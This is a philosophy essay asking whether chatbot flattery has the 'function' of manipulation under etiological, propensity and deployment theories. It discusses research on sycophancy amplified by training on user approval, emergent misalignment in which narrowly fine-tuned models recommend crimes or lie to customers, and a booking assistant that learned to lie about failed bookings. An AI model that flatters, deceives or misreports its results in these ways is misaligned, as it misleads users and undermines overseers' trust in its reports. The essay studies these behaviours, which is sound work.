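Flattery makes up 480 of the 640 approved answers, or 75%. A student that matches the approved answers will therefore flatter in 75% of its answers, while one that matches all the answers will flatter in 60%. The 15-percentage-point difference is due to flattery's effect on users. If users had approved both kinds equally often, the share would have stayed at 60%, with no selection for flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a similar result for training on human preferences, where sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers.

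This student's flattery can have the function of winning approval on both historical views, because selection has acted on the examples that shaped it. It can also have that function during training on the propensity theory, because a flattering answer is more likely to reach the training set if it pleases the user. After release, approval gives the flattery a function only if the approval also affects whether the company keeps the habit.

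The case also makes Butlin's distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning less sharp. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the objective for supervised learning on rewarded answers as

Σ μ(τ) R(τ) log π(τ)

where μ(τ) is the frequency of an answer τ in the data, R(τ) is its reward and π(τ) is the probability that the student gives it. Answers without a positive reward count as zero. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which every reward is 1 and the frequencies do not depend on the student. With users' approval as the filter, R is 1 for approved answers and 0 for the rest, so information about consequences enters through the choice of data.

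Whether this could make the student an agent depends, as it did for the teacher, on whether users judge single answers or whole conversations. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, as enough for agency. This method records the total reward that followed each action and then favours the actions that did best. Developers would be doing something very similar if they repeatedly let a student talk to users, kept its best whole conversations and trained it on those. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that a related method, a variant of expert iteration, produced manipulative habits similar to those produced by their main method. They attribute these habits to the imperfect feedback rather than the optimisation method.

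Filtering and reinforcement learning can still have different results. Chaudhry (2026) compared them in *Is it RL or Data?*, using the same counting problems and the same answer-checking program. Reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8%, while training on correct answers from the original model left it at 66.9%. Three rounds of filtering, with new answers from the updated model each time, raised it to 70.1%. Reinforcement learning also uses wrong answers, which filtering discards. Counting problems are very different from flattery, but the result is a reason not to assume that a filter produced a habit just because it favoured that habit. To check, an auditor would have to compare the student with one trained on unfiltered answers.

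### A chain of ten students

Suppose the rewarded teacher trains a student, that student trains another, and so on until there are ten. If each student flatters 95% as often as its own teacher, the tenth flatters in

0.9 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

or 54% of its answers. Distillation compares each student only with the one before, so errors can accumulate, much as they would if proof-readers checked each edition of a book against the previous edition and never against the manuscript.

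The copying clause allows for such a chain. Millikan's definition includes copies of copies, and Kiritani explains that an item's ancestors include anything it descends from through successive reproductions. Kiritani uses this to explain how a name keeps its reference as it passes between speakers. Each speaker intends to refer to whoever the previous speaker referred to, and each use succeeds. Distilled students have no comparable intention, and the first nine may never have talked to a user. But the three conditions require only that some ancestors performed the function, and the teacher's answers performed it.

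The function may have lapsed by the tenth student, because no process has favoured flattery for its effect on users since the original training. Millikan finds Schwartz's version of the theory sensible. On that version, the tenth student's flattery has the function only if it still sometimes keeps users talking. She also allows a looser way of speaking. Babies who fall into very cold water stop breathing and go into a kind of hibernation, and she thinks we can simply say that this response has a function it seldom performs.

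On the propensity theory, if the first nine students only write examples for the next student, their flattery does not have the function of keeping users talking, because the next student will copy it whether or not it would work on anyone. The tenth student's flattery acquires this function once that model is on sale to people whose responses affect its future.

### The premise in dispute

The two sides can agree about all these causal facts and still disagree about what counts as reproduction. But it would be hard to deny that imitation ever counts, because words and customs also pass between people by imitation, and Millikan's theory is meant to cover them. Whether the function passes to the student depends on the definition of reproduction only in special cases, such as the student that copied the teacher's phrases without their timing.

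Most of the disagreement therefore depends on whether selection must act on the item itself. Taken literally, that requirement would mean that a newborn's heart has no function. Someone who denies that function is inherited might instead require every act of copying to favour the trait for its effects, but DNA copying doesn't meet this condition. Cells even have enzymes that check new DNA against the old. A gene can be copied for resemblance and still have a function, because faithful copying lets it keep doing what it did before.

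Garson's generalised theory doesn't support the stricter requirement. As Roloff notes, a thing can have a function through outlasting its rivals whether or not it also has one through reproduction. The student's flattery could therefore have the functions of resembling the teacher's and of keeping users talking. Anyone who denies inheritance would have to claim that the student's own training is the only source of its functions, which neither Garson's theory nor Butlin's argument about agency establishes.

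The case for inheritance is therefore the stronger one within the etiological theory, but it has the uncomfortable consequence that identically trained students can differ in function. If two companies bought the same set of answers, one from the rewarded teacher and the other from the fluke teacher, and trained identical students on them in the same way, only the first student's flattery would have the function of keeping users talking.

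## Persuasive habits that no training step rewarded

The fluke teacher learned to flatter because of the accidental order of its training examples. A model can also acquire a persuasive habit that nobody rewarded in less artificial ways. It may learn the habit from human writing or as a side effect of training that rewarded something else, or training on one narrow subject may change how it behaves on every other subject.

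### Rhetoric from human text

In pre-training, developers give a language model an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights to raise the probability of each token that came next. Much of that text was written to influence people. Suppose mail-order firms tried many endings for their letters and kept "only two left at this price" because it sold the most, and other firms then copied it. A model trained on thousands of these letters may add the line when asked to describe a kettle. Pre-training made the line likely because it came next in the letters, and the training score did not depend on whether anyone bought anything.

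In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They hold that a model's internal states can be about things in the world only if a history of selection gave those states the function of carrying information about those things. Their main argument concerns the training that follows pre-training, when developers reward accuracy. More tentatively, they argue that training on prediction alone is sometimes enough. A model trained only on the moves of a board game may come to track the position of the pieces, because that is the most efficient way to predict legal moves.

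The same could be true of sales letters. Their writers used what worked, so a model will predict them better if its internal states track what persuades buyers. This argument would give those states the function of tracking persuasion, but it doesn't follow that the lines the model writes, or its habit of writing them, have the function of persuading anyone. A state that helps to predict a con man's next sentence has served its function once the prediction is right, whether or not his victim is persuaded.

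*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) offers an argument that might let the sales line keep its own function. Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model's internal states functions that concern the world, since a model could learn to predict an invented language whose words referred to nothing. But on Millikan's theory, a word's meaning does not depend on the mind of whoever produces it. A word's stabilising function is the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it. A new use belongs to the word's lineage if this function helps explain why the word has appeared again.

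An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand does not continue the lineage. In Grindrod's view, a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one does not either, but a language model does, because its training made it sensitive to the factors that lead people to use a word on a particular occasion. Grindrod concedes that the function explains a model's words in an unusual way, through the analysis of a vast record of past use.

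Stabilising functions don't fit manipulation well, because they depend on both sides having a reason to continue. If sellers' claims were always false, buyers would stop believing them. But sellers also copy a sales line from one another because it sells, whether or not buyers gain from it, which satisfies Millikan's copying clause. If a teacher model's function can pass to a student model that imitates it, the sales line's function can pass to a model that only predicts what sellers write.

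However, much familiar rhetoric survived for reasons other than persuading readers. People copy some phrases because they are fashionable, and novelists write courtiers who flatter to amuse the public. A model learns from all these texts together. On the etiological theory, the function of the model's flattery depends on which texts explain it, and developers could rarely find that out without training another model on a different selection of text.

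The propensity theory doesn't require this investigation. Pre-training would teach the model the line about the kettle whether or not it sold anything, so the line does not have the function of selling relative to pre-training. It acquires that function if a shop uses the model to write product descriptions and higher sales make the shop more likely to keep the habit.

### Selection of a habit and selection for it

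Polar bears' coats show selection *of* weight but selection *for* warmth, a distinction that Elliott Sober introduced in 1984 and illustrated with a child's toy. The toy is a closed tube that holds balls of several sizes and is divided by shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. All the smallest balls are green, and only they reach the bottom when the child shakes the tube. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Painting a large ball green would not get it through the holes.

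Confident language could spread through a model's answers in the same way. Suppose a model answers one factual question many times, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the fact is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model tends to sound confident when it gets the fact right. The average reward is 0.6. Under the simple rule used earlier, the share of each kind of answer changes by its current share times its reward minus the average, with the subtraction done first.

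| Answer | Share before | Reward | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 40% | 1 | 56% |
| Hesitant and correct | 20% | 1 | 28% |
| Confident and wrong | 10% | 0 | 4% |
| Hesitant and wrong | 30% | 0 | 12% |

Confident answers rise from 50% to 60% of the total, although the program never checked the tone. Two thirds of correct answers were confident both before and after the training step, as were a quarter of wrong answers. With correctness held fixed, tone made no difference to an answer's success, so there was selection of confidence but not selection for it. On the etiological theory, the confident tone therefore does not have the function of winning users' trust, even if it has that effect.

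Now suppose that people score the answers. They cannot check every fact, so they approve half of the answers that are confident but wrong. After one step, about 45% of the wrong answers are confident, instead of 25%. The confident tone now earns reward by itself, so training selects for it, and it acquires the function of winning approval.

Real models are harder to diagnose because the same weights affect many answers. A model that developers reward only for correct facts may learn to sound confident about everything, including what it gets wrong. A rise in confident mistakes therefore doesn't prove that training selected for confidence. A better test would be to give the graders the same answer in a confident tone and a hesitant one and compare the scores.

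OLMo 3's tendency to abandon correct answers when users object looks like a real by-product, since its developers were only trying to select better answers.

On the propensity theory, the confident tone likewise has no function relative to training with the fact-checking program, because winning trust would not raise the reward. After release, the tone has the function of winning trust if that trust makes the company more likely to keep using the model. Unlike the pause before an answer, the tone is avoidable, because a replacement model could give the same facts more hesitantly.

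### Behaviour that was not in the training data

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers on tasks unrelated to code, about 20% of the time according to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), compared with 0% before. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect, so the flaws alone were not responsible.

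In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect and also produced it by training models on bad advice about eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment.

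Later experiments have produced higher rates. Wang and colleagues cite work by Edward Turner and others in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data. Each model gave 1,344 answers to prompts outside its training subject. The studies use different prompts and criteria, so their rates are not directly comparable.

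Bad advice, such as telling someone to rob a bank, isn't obviously manipulation. The closest evidence on manipulation concerns dishonesty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to a neutral question with their answers under pressure to say something else. One misaligned model told customers that a product was healthy, although in a neutral setting it acknowledged that the product was under investigation for harmful substances.

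Training Llama-3.1-8B on wrong maths answers instead of correct ones reduced its honesty score on one part of the test from 56.9 to 34.3, but did not make it less honest on questions about disinformation. On a separate test of deception, the rate for sycophancy was 34.9% after training on badly insecure code and 12.5% after training on normal code. These percentages suggest that the sycophancy part had only about 43 questions, so a few answers could change them noticeably. Neither test measured whether anyone believed what the models said.

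A company could cause such changes by accident. When Hu and colleagues added bad medical advice to ordinary training data, 1% was enough to reduce Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by a quarter, although Llama's fell by only 8%. Scores on general ability tests did not systematically decline, so a company that ran only those tests would not notice the problem.

Training by reward can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it became broadly misaligned. They note that the earlier results might have been a kind of distillation, because the bad answers came from another model instructed to be wrong. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than those answers, so the broader behaviour must depend largely on something already in the model.

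Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. The feature with the greatest influence on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned fine-tuned versions behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches a model many such personas, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the ones that make bad advice more likely, along with the rest of their behaviour.

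If they are right, this is partly another case of selection of a habit without selection for it. Training favoured the persona because it produced wrong answers about cars, so on the etiological theory producing those answers may be its function. Its readiness to lie to customers is a side effect. On the propensity theory, whether a habit has a function depends on what happens after release. A company that finds its chatbot recommending bank robbery will probably withdraw it, in which case the advice does not have the function of influencing people, however many follow it. Lies that increase sales could have that function from the first day, if the sales make the company more likely to keep the habit.

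### The nearest counterpart to Swampman

Of the habits language models actually have, those that arise by generalisation seem closest to Swampman's. A weight copy or a distilled student has a predecessor that behaved as it does. A model with a confident tone gave confident answers throughout its training, so we can at least ask what those answers achieved. But when the model trained on car advice first told someone to rob a bank, nothing like that answer had occurred in its fine-tuning, so there were no earlier successes to explain it.

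The resemblance to Swampman is limited because these habits do not arise by coincidence. Researchers have produced similar changes in several models by training them on several subjects. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a closer imaginary case, in which one model goes through pre-training and then learns from human preferences, while another goes through pre-training only but ends up with the same weights by coincidence. The second model has a history, but not one that could give it the functions that the first acquired from people's preferences. A model with a generalised habit also has the wrong kind of history, although no coincidence is involved.

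If the habit inherits a function from the text that the model's persona came from, that function is probably to entertain. Most of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found most influential involve sarcasm or fiction, and a villain's speech in a novel survives because readers enjoy it, not because it ever deceived anyone.

Papineau defended the historical theory on the ground that swamp creatures are imaginary, but generalised habits are real, so this defence does not cover them. An etiological theorist must say that the model that lied about the product did not deceive its customers in the functional sense. Artiga and Paternotte called their mutants' misleading signals a collective error, but "error" is a poor word for the behaviour of a model that answers correctly when a false answer would not be useful. "Side effect" is more accurate, and it lets the theorist accept that the lie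 is systematic while denying that its function is to mislead. This position is consistent, but it is less comfortable here than for the confident tone, because the lie is a response to a situation in which a false belief would be useful.

### How an unselected habit acquires a history

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief fine-tuning would start to give functions to a model whose weights had arisen by chance. Grindrod had objected that pre-training is what makes language models impressive, so such a minor procedure could hardly make the difference between meaning and its absence. They replied that a model's performance is a separate matter from whether its states have functions. Likewise, a little training on users' reactions can change why a model's flattery is there, even if it hardly changes the flattery itself.

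In one experiment, Hu and colleagues show how users' approval could do this. They had language models play people seeking help from a therapy chatbot in 50 scenarios, such as a recovering alcoholic's urge to drink. Some simulated users were benign, while others had a bias that could lead them to approve of unethical answers. All rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot, a Llama model, on the 10,000 highest-rated ones. The table shows the chatbot's rates on the deception test after this training.

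| Biased users | Sycophancy | Whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 14.0% | 26.9% |
| None | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 37.2% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 37.2% | 36.5% |

The training may have created habits of both kinds. If the chatbot learned to tell an alcoholic that one drink would do no harm because such answers earned high ratings, that habit has the function of winning approval. But its extra dishonesty on the deception test seems to be generalisation again, since the test was not about therapy and no user had rated the chatbot's answers to it. That dishonesty would acquire the same function only if users encountered it, approved of it and so caused later training to preserve or strengthen it.

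A habit can also acquire a history of selection without any change to the weights. Wang and colleagues found that training on only 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused, so a company can make a rival version without an unwanted habit with little extra training. Suppose a chatbot has begun to flatter people after training on something unrelated. The company makes a plainer version and gives each version to half its users for a month. Of the users with the flattering version, 61% come back, compared with 55% of those with the plainer one, so the company keeps the flattering version.

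If users came back to one version of the chatbot because it flattered them, the flattery is now there partly because it kept users, and a theory that counts selection between versions can give it that function. If they came back because the flattering version answered faster, there was selection of flattery but not selection for it. If the company had never made a second version, there would have been no selection, but on Buller's weaker theory the flattery might still have a function because keeping users helped the chatbot survive.

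## Functions set by designers, deployers and users

When a company keeps the version of a chatbot that brings more users back, it gives that version's behaviour a history of selection, but it also acts for a purpose. On one common view, a purpose is enough to give an artefact a function, even if the artefact has no history of success and no present tendency to succeed. Artiga and Paternotte give the example of an unused screwdriver.

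Philosophers disagree about whose purposes determine an artefact's function. According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), some derive it from the designers' intentions and others from the users' practices and goals. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) takes up Ehrenberg's distinction between an artefact's design function and its use function. Philosophers usually treat the design function as the proper function, but even those who do accept that a use function can eventually replace it, as happened with the Slinky.

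Not every use should determine an artefact's function, since propping a door open with a laptop doesn't make the laptop a doorstop. In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) understand artefacts through use plans, roughly the series of actions by which people use them to reach a goal. That suggests a way to exclude the doorstop case, because no established plan for using a laptop includes holding doors open.

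### Deployment functions

The philosopher Iwan Williams applied this approach to AI in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at the July 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). His subject was representation. When a language model processes a sentence about grapefruits, does its internal activity represent the fruit or only the word? Many philosophers answer by asking what training selected that activity to carry information about. Iwan Williams replies that AI systems are artefacts, so people's purposes may matter more than training. He gives two definitions:

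- A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to a deployment function of the whole system by doing F.

If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, even if training rewarded it only for predicting the next token.

The second definition is a reply to Hurshman, who argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions. A watchmaker can intend a spring to drive the hands because she knows what springs do, but the engineers who train a neural network have no such beliefs about its parts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes neural networks as grown, not built, and notes that researchers typically do not know how their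 models perform a task. If a part can have an intended function only when somebody has a belief about what it does, the parts of these networks have no intended functions.

Iwan Williams accepts that the engineers don't know what a network's parts do, but denies that this stops the parts from having functions. His example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals help it last by forming plates. Williams concludes that forming plates was the minerals' function. In the same way, a purpose for the whole network can give functions to parts that nobody understands.

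This seems a good reply to Hurshman, but the definition has the same trouble with defective items as the propensity theory. If the minerals in a bad batch of concrete form crumbly lumps, the definition, read literally, gives them no function to fail at. Here too one could assign functions to types, by comparing each component of a damaged model with its counterpart in an intact copy. But two components are presumably counterparts because somebody copied both from the same original, so the account would then depend a little on history.

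### Three requirements

Iwan Williams thinks a theory of function for AI representation should meet three requirements. The first is normativity, or the possibility of malfunction. He contrasts deployment functions with those that Robert Cummins described in 1975, which are the causal roles that parts play in a larger system. Much research on how networks work looks for such roles. Rabiza, for example, describes explaining an opaque system as finding its functionally relevant neurons, layers or circuits and working out what each one does. If a circuit's role changes, it only has a different role on Cummins's account, but it may be malfunctioning on Iwan Williams's account because people still want the system to do its job.

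Second, the theory must allow for misrepresentation. If a component's function is to carry information about whether a tumour is present, and it is active when there is no tumour, it has misrepresented the scan. Etiological functions also meet both requirements.

He argues that only deployment functions meet the third requirement, relevance to what researchers want to explain. Researchers who look inside models usually want to predict failures and make the models more useful. They judge success by the task people now use a model for, which may differ from the one its training rewarded.

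His proposal does not mention manipulation, so applying it there extends it. Flattery is a habit of the whole model rather than a component like a circuit, although it can contribute to the model's purpose in much the same way. The third requirement is also less clearly an advantage here, because on Pepp and her colleagues' account manipulation depends on why a behaviour is present, which is partly a question about the past. The role of users' and designers' intentions is unsettled even for representation. P1's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme in which Iwan Williams takes part, lists it among its open questions.

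### A student that works as a tutor

Suppose a school deploys a distilled model to teach children mathematics. The model's deployment function is tutoring, whatever its teacher model was trained to do. Its habit of breaking problems into steps helps the children learn, so that habit has a deployment function too. When the model tells a girl that her mistaken proof is brilliant, she stops looking for the mistake. This flattery doesn't contribute to tutoring, so it has no deployment function.

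The flattery was never supposed to do anything, so strictly speaking only the tutor malfunctions. If manipulation requires a function, and deployment functions are the only kind, then the girl's tutor is faulty but not manipulative.

The verdict changes if praise serves the school's purpose. A discouraged child may keep practising because the tutor praises her, and the praise then has the function of keeping her at work. Whether it also manipulates her depends on what else philosophers require for manipulation. On Klenk's view, for instance, it matters whether the praise is meant to show her a reason to continue.

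It can also be unclear what the school's purpose is. *Technological Understanding* (2025) separates an artefact's direct aim, which the artefact itself embodies, from the ultimate aim, which the direct aim may serve only partly. The school ultimately wants children to learn mathematics, but it may set the tutor up to get them through a course. Suppose that out of 100 children the results, in invented figures, are these:

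| | Finish the course | Pass the examination |
|---|---|---|
| With flattery | 80 | 40 |
| Without flattery | 60 | 45 |

Flattery helps the tutor get children through the course, which is the direct aim, but works against teaching them, which is the ultimate aim. It therefore has a function if the direct aim determines what the tutor is for, but not if the ultimate aim does. The ultimate aim seems the better standard for calling something a fault, since the school would presumably give up the completion figures if it saw the examination results.

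The social setting also matters. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) discusses Carrara and Vermaas's view that two artefacts designed to do the same thing can differ in identity if they operate in social contexts with different expectations and standards. A mathematics tutor in a school and the same tutor on a puzzle site for retired people might be such a pair. A generous compliment could mislead a child before an examination, but it may be what the retired people want from the site.

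These conclusions often match those of the propensity theory, which also lets one set of weights have different functions in two products. The two views disagree when a system's purpose doesn't affect whether it is kept. If a charity will run the tutor until its grant ends, however little the children learn, teaching is still the tutor's purpose even though it has no effect on the tutor's chances of being kept.

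### A deployer who wants engagement

Suppose a company deploys the student to keep people talking, and the student does this by flattering them, though the company has no idea how it works. Under the component definition, the function of the flattery is to please users, because that is how it contributes to the company's purpose, just as forming plates was the function of the minerals. This holds even if nobody at the company has thought about praise. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) warns that this may happen systematically, because a trained system can find means that achieve the end its designers specified but conflict with what they intended.

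That conflict makes the comparison with concrete less secure. The Romans would presumably have welcomed the plates, but the company might object to the flattery. If it wanted to keep people talking *by giving them useful answers*, flattery doesn't serve that purpose and is again a fault. Companies rarely describe their purposes so exactly, and they have an interest in choosing the more favourable description afterwards. An auditor would do better to look at which metrics the managers follow and what they do when engagement and usefulness conflict.

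The opposite danger is finding functions everywhere. Nearly every commercial chatbot is deployed to make money. If that counts as its deployment function, then any habit that raises revenue has a function, including flattery in a product designed to give honest advice. Krstić's distinction between a behaviour's function and its benefit helps here. The company deploys the adviser to give advice, and revenue is the benefit it hopes to get from advice people will pay for. But the two definitions do not supply this distinction, so it needs another source.

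### A model that runs for no one's purpose

The swamp chatbot is a duplicate of the teacher model, formed by chance. The company deploys it to keep people talking, as it would have deployed the teacher, so its flattery has that function from the first answer.

The view is harder to accept once the deployer is gone. Suppose the student's company closes, but a forgotten server keeps running the model on a public page. The student still has the function its designers gave it, which is to be a competent product. A woman then uses it to get advice on her business plan. Its flattery contributes to neither purpose, so on this view the flattery has no function, though it may mislead her as much as it misled any customer. If functions pass by copying, the flattery still has the function of keeping her talking.

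Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems can pursue goals autonomously but depend on human goals built into their design. Popa infers that the systems cannot be morally responsible and that we should look to the people and social arrangements behind them. In the case of the forgotten server, this suggests the woman's complaint is that whoever left the model running was negligent. That seems right about blame, but the flattery may still have been manipulative, since function-based accounts were meant to allow for manipulation that nobody is to blame for.

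### When the deployer and the user want different things

Suppose the owner of a companion app deploys a model to keep a user talking, and the user turns to it to find out whether his novel is any good. By the first definition, the model has both functions. Its flattery serves the owner's purpose but obstructs the user's, so whether the flattery is a fault depends on whose purpose we mean. But to judge whether it is manipulative, we need to know whose purpose counts.

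Letting the owner's purpose alone settle the matter seems unfair, because the man probably got his idea of what the app is for from the owner. In *Knowledge of artefact functions*, Houkes argues that we know what artefacts are properly for mainly through testimony and a social division of labour. Most people rely on those who make and sell a device to tell them what it does, rather than working it out by examining it. If the owner advertises an honest critic but runs the app to prolong conversations, the flattery serves the owner's purpose by defeating the purpose advertised to the man. This mismatch looks like a good sign of manipulation, and an auditor could find it by comparing the advertisements with how the company manages the product.

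Users can also give a system's output a function that conflicts with its designers' purpose. Suppose a nervous applicant asks a tutor designed for honest feedback to tell her, before an interview, how wonderful she is. The flattery has a function for her but none for the designers, yet she is hardly its victim. If a fraudster uses the same tutor to write charming letters to widows, the letters have the function of influencing the widows, and the fraudster's purpose makes them manipulative. In each case, the relevant purpose seems to be that of whoever is using the system to influence the person concerned. The applicant is using it on herself and knows what she will get, so nobody else is manipulating her.

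### Whether the intentions return

Function-based accounts of manipulation were meant to let us judge influence without finding an intention behind it. Deployment functions keep part of this advantage, even though they depend on intentions. We don't have to decide whether the model itself intends anything, and nobody at the company has to intend to flatter or trick users. In Klenk's subscription trap example, the trap has a function simply because it contributes to the sales that the website's owner wants.

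Pepp and her colleagues imagine an Instagram engineer whose case is more difficult. Showing the insurrection videos served his purpose if he wanted to maximise viewing time. But if he wanted to show people what interested them, the videos may have served only his faulty measure of interest, and showing them to horrified viewers was a malfunction. Yet the case was meant to show that these viewers were manipulated whatever the engineer intended. It still does on the etiological theory, because training favoured the videos for holding people's attention.

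In a similar case, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a booking assistant that learned to lie about failed bookings. A deployer wants such an assistant to book tickets, so the lie is a fault relative to the deployer's purpose. Artiga and Paternotte let functions come from either intention or selection, so they could add that the lie also does what training selected it to do.

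## What each theory is good for when judging manipulation

Suppose that six chatbots flatter their users in the same words and that this is an objectionable kind of influence, so only its function is in doubt. The table shows whether each chatbot's flattery has the function of keeping users talking. The answers depend on the assumptions that functions pass from a model to its copies and to models distilled from it, and that a company is more likely to retain the flattery if it keeps users talking, except in the code-review tool, where long conversations delay the work.

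| Model and its use | Etiological | Propensity | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewarded teacher, run to keep people talking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An exact copy, run for the same purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An exact copy in a code-review tool | Yes, unless the function has lapsed | No | No |
| A distilled student, sold as a competent assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model that flatters as a side effect of other training, run to keep people talking | No | Yes | Yes |
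| A chance duplicate of the teacher, run to keep people talking | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of the three theories gives a different set of verdicts. On the etiological theory, the verdict depends on how the flattery got into the model. On the other two, it depends on how people now use the model. Those two theories disagree only about the student, whose flattery helps sales but does not serve the purpose the company sells it for.

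One way to choose between the theories is to ask what a judgment of manipulation is for. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, do this for intention in law. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. Contract law uses intention to separate binding promises from other talk, so outward signs are enough. Criminal law uses it to decide how much blame someone deserves, so it distinguishes purpose from knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Gervais and Nay conclude that whether the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional depends on the legal purpose, not on whether the system has a mind.

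The same approach may work for functions, but it doesn't let people call something manipulative whenever that is convenient. The Virginia court still had to find out what the man's words had conveyed. Similarly, each use of "manipulative" makes certain facts about a chatbot's past or present relevant.

### Explaining a habit and preventing harm

An engineer who wants to stop a chatbot from flattering needs to know why it flatters. If a reward for long conversations produced the habit, the next version will flatter too unless she changes the reward. If the chatbot learned the habit from another model's answers, changing the reward will do nothing, so she has to correct or replace those answers. If the habit is a side effect of training on an unrelated subject, she has to find out which one. The flattery may affect users the same way in all three cases, so she can't work out what to do from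 the chatbot's present tendencies.

The habit's history matters less to someone who wants to prevent harm, because the chance duplicate will mislead as many people next month as the teacher would. That person needs to know how the flattery affects people now, but the propensity theory does not assign functions on quite that basis. For example, if a charity will run a tutor until its grant ends, the tutor's flattery has no function on that theory, though it misleads the children in the meantime.

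The propensity theory does help to predict how long a harmful habit will last. Suppose that each of two chatbots leads 20,000 people a quarter into bad decisions. One company gains sales from the flattery and keeps the habit after each quarterly review with probability 0.9. The other loses customers because of it and keeps the habit with probability 0.5. If the probability is q, the habit lasts on average

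1 / (1 − q)

quarters, counting the current one. That is 10 quarters at the company that gains sales and 2 at the company that loses customers, so the expected numbers of bad decisions are 200,000 and 40,000. The two habits do equal harm today, but a regulator with time for only one investigation should start with the one that helps to keep itself in use.

### Whose history matters for blame

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's past affects his moral responsibility. Harry Frankfurt held a structural view, which Mele quotes and opposes in *Moral Responsibility* (2025). On this view, someone who wholeheartedly endorses a desire that fits the rest of his psychology is responsible for acting on it, however he came to have it. Mele imagines an exceptionally nice woman who worked hard to become that way. Overnight, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer without her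 consent, and the next morning she acts on them. Many people would say that she isn't responsible for what she does, although she endorses her new values as wholeheartedly as a killer who wasn't manipulated.

McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, defends the structural view and argues that historical theorists have not refuted it. Stories about manipulation are often used to argue that nobody is responsible if earlier events determine everything we do. The argument is that the manipulated person is not responsible, and that an ordinary person in a deterministic world does not differ from her in any way that matters. A "soft-line" reply is that they do differ in a way that matters, for instance in their histories. A "hard-line" reply is that even the manipulated person can be responsible. McKenna recommends the hard line wherever possible, while admitting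 that it goes against a strong intuition.

Historical theorists also disagree about what responsibility requires of a person's past. As Mele reports, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people become responsible by coming to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world, and as fair targets of attitudes like resentment. This view of themselves must also be based on evidence in an appropriate way. If that means learning from the results of earlier actions, Swampman could not be responsible for the first thing he did. Mele thinks that stories about manipulation don't justify such a strong requirement. He thinks they show at most that a responsible person must *lack* a certain kind of past, a requirement that beings like Swampman, whom David Zimmerman calls "instant agents", would meet.

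Mele's point also applies to the etiological theory of manipulation. The example in which a stranger's face makes Daniel want a drink shows that accidental influence is not manipulation. It doesn't show that manipulative behaviour must have a history of selection, because a propensity theorist can also exclude this case. A theory could instead require only that manipulative behaviour not have an innocent history, but its defenders would then have to say which histories are innocent.

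The debate about responsibility concerns the past of the person who acts. Suppose a chatbot praises a woman's business plan, and because of this she invests money borrowed from her brother and loses it. Whether her brother should blame her may depend on how she came to believe in the plan. But it would be odd to excuse her if the praise came from the teacher and not if it came from the chance duplicate, since both would have affected her in the same way. The philosophers' stories are also far more extreme. McKenna discusses people whose psychology someone has altered on a large scale, whereas the chatbot gave her one false belief. A companion app that changed a user's values over several years would be a closer parallel.

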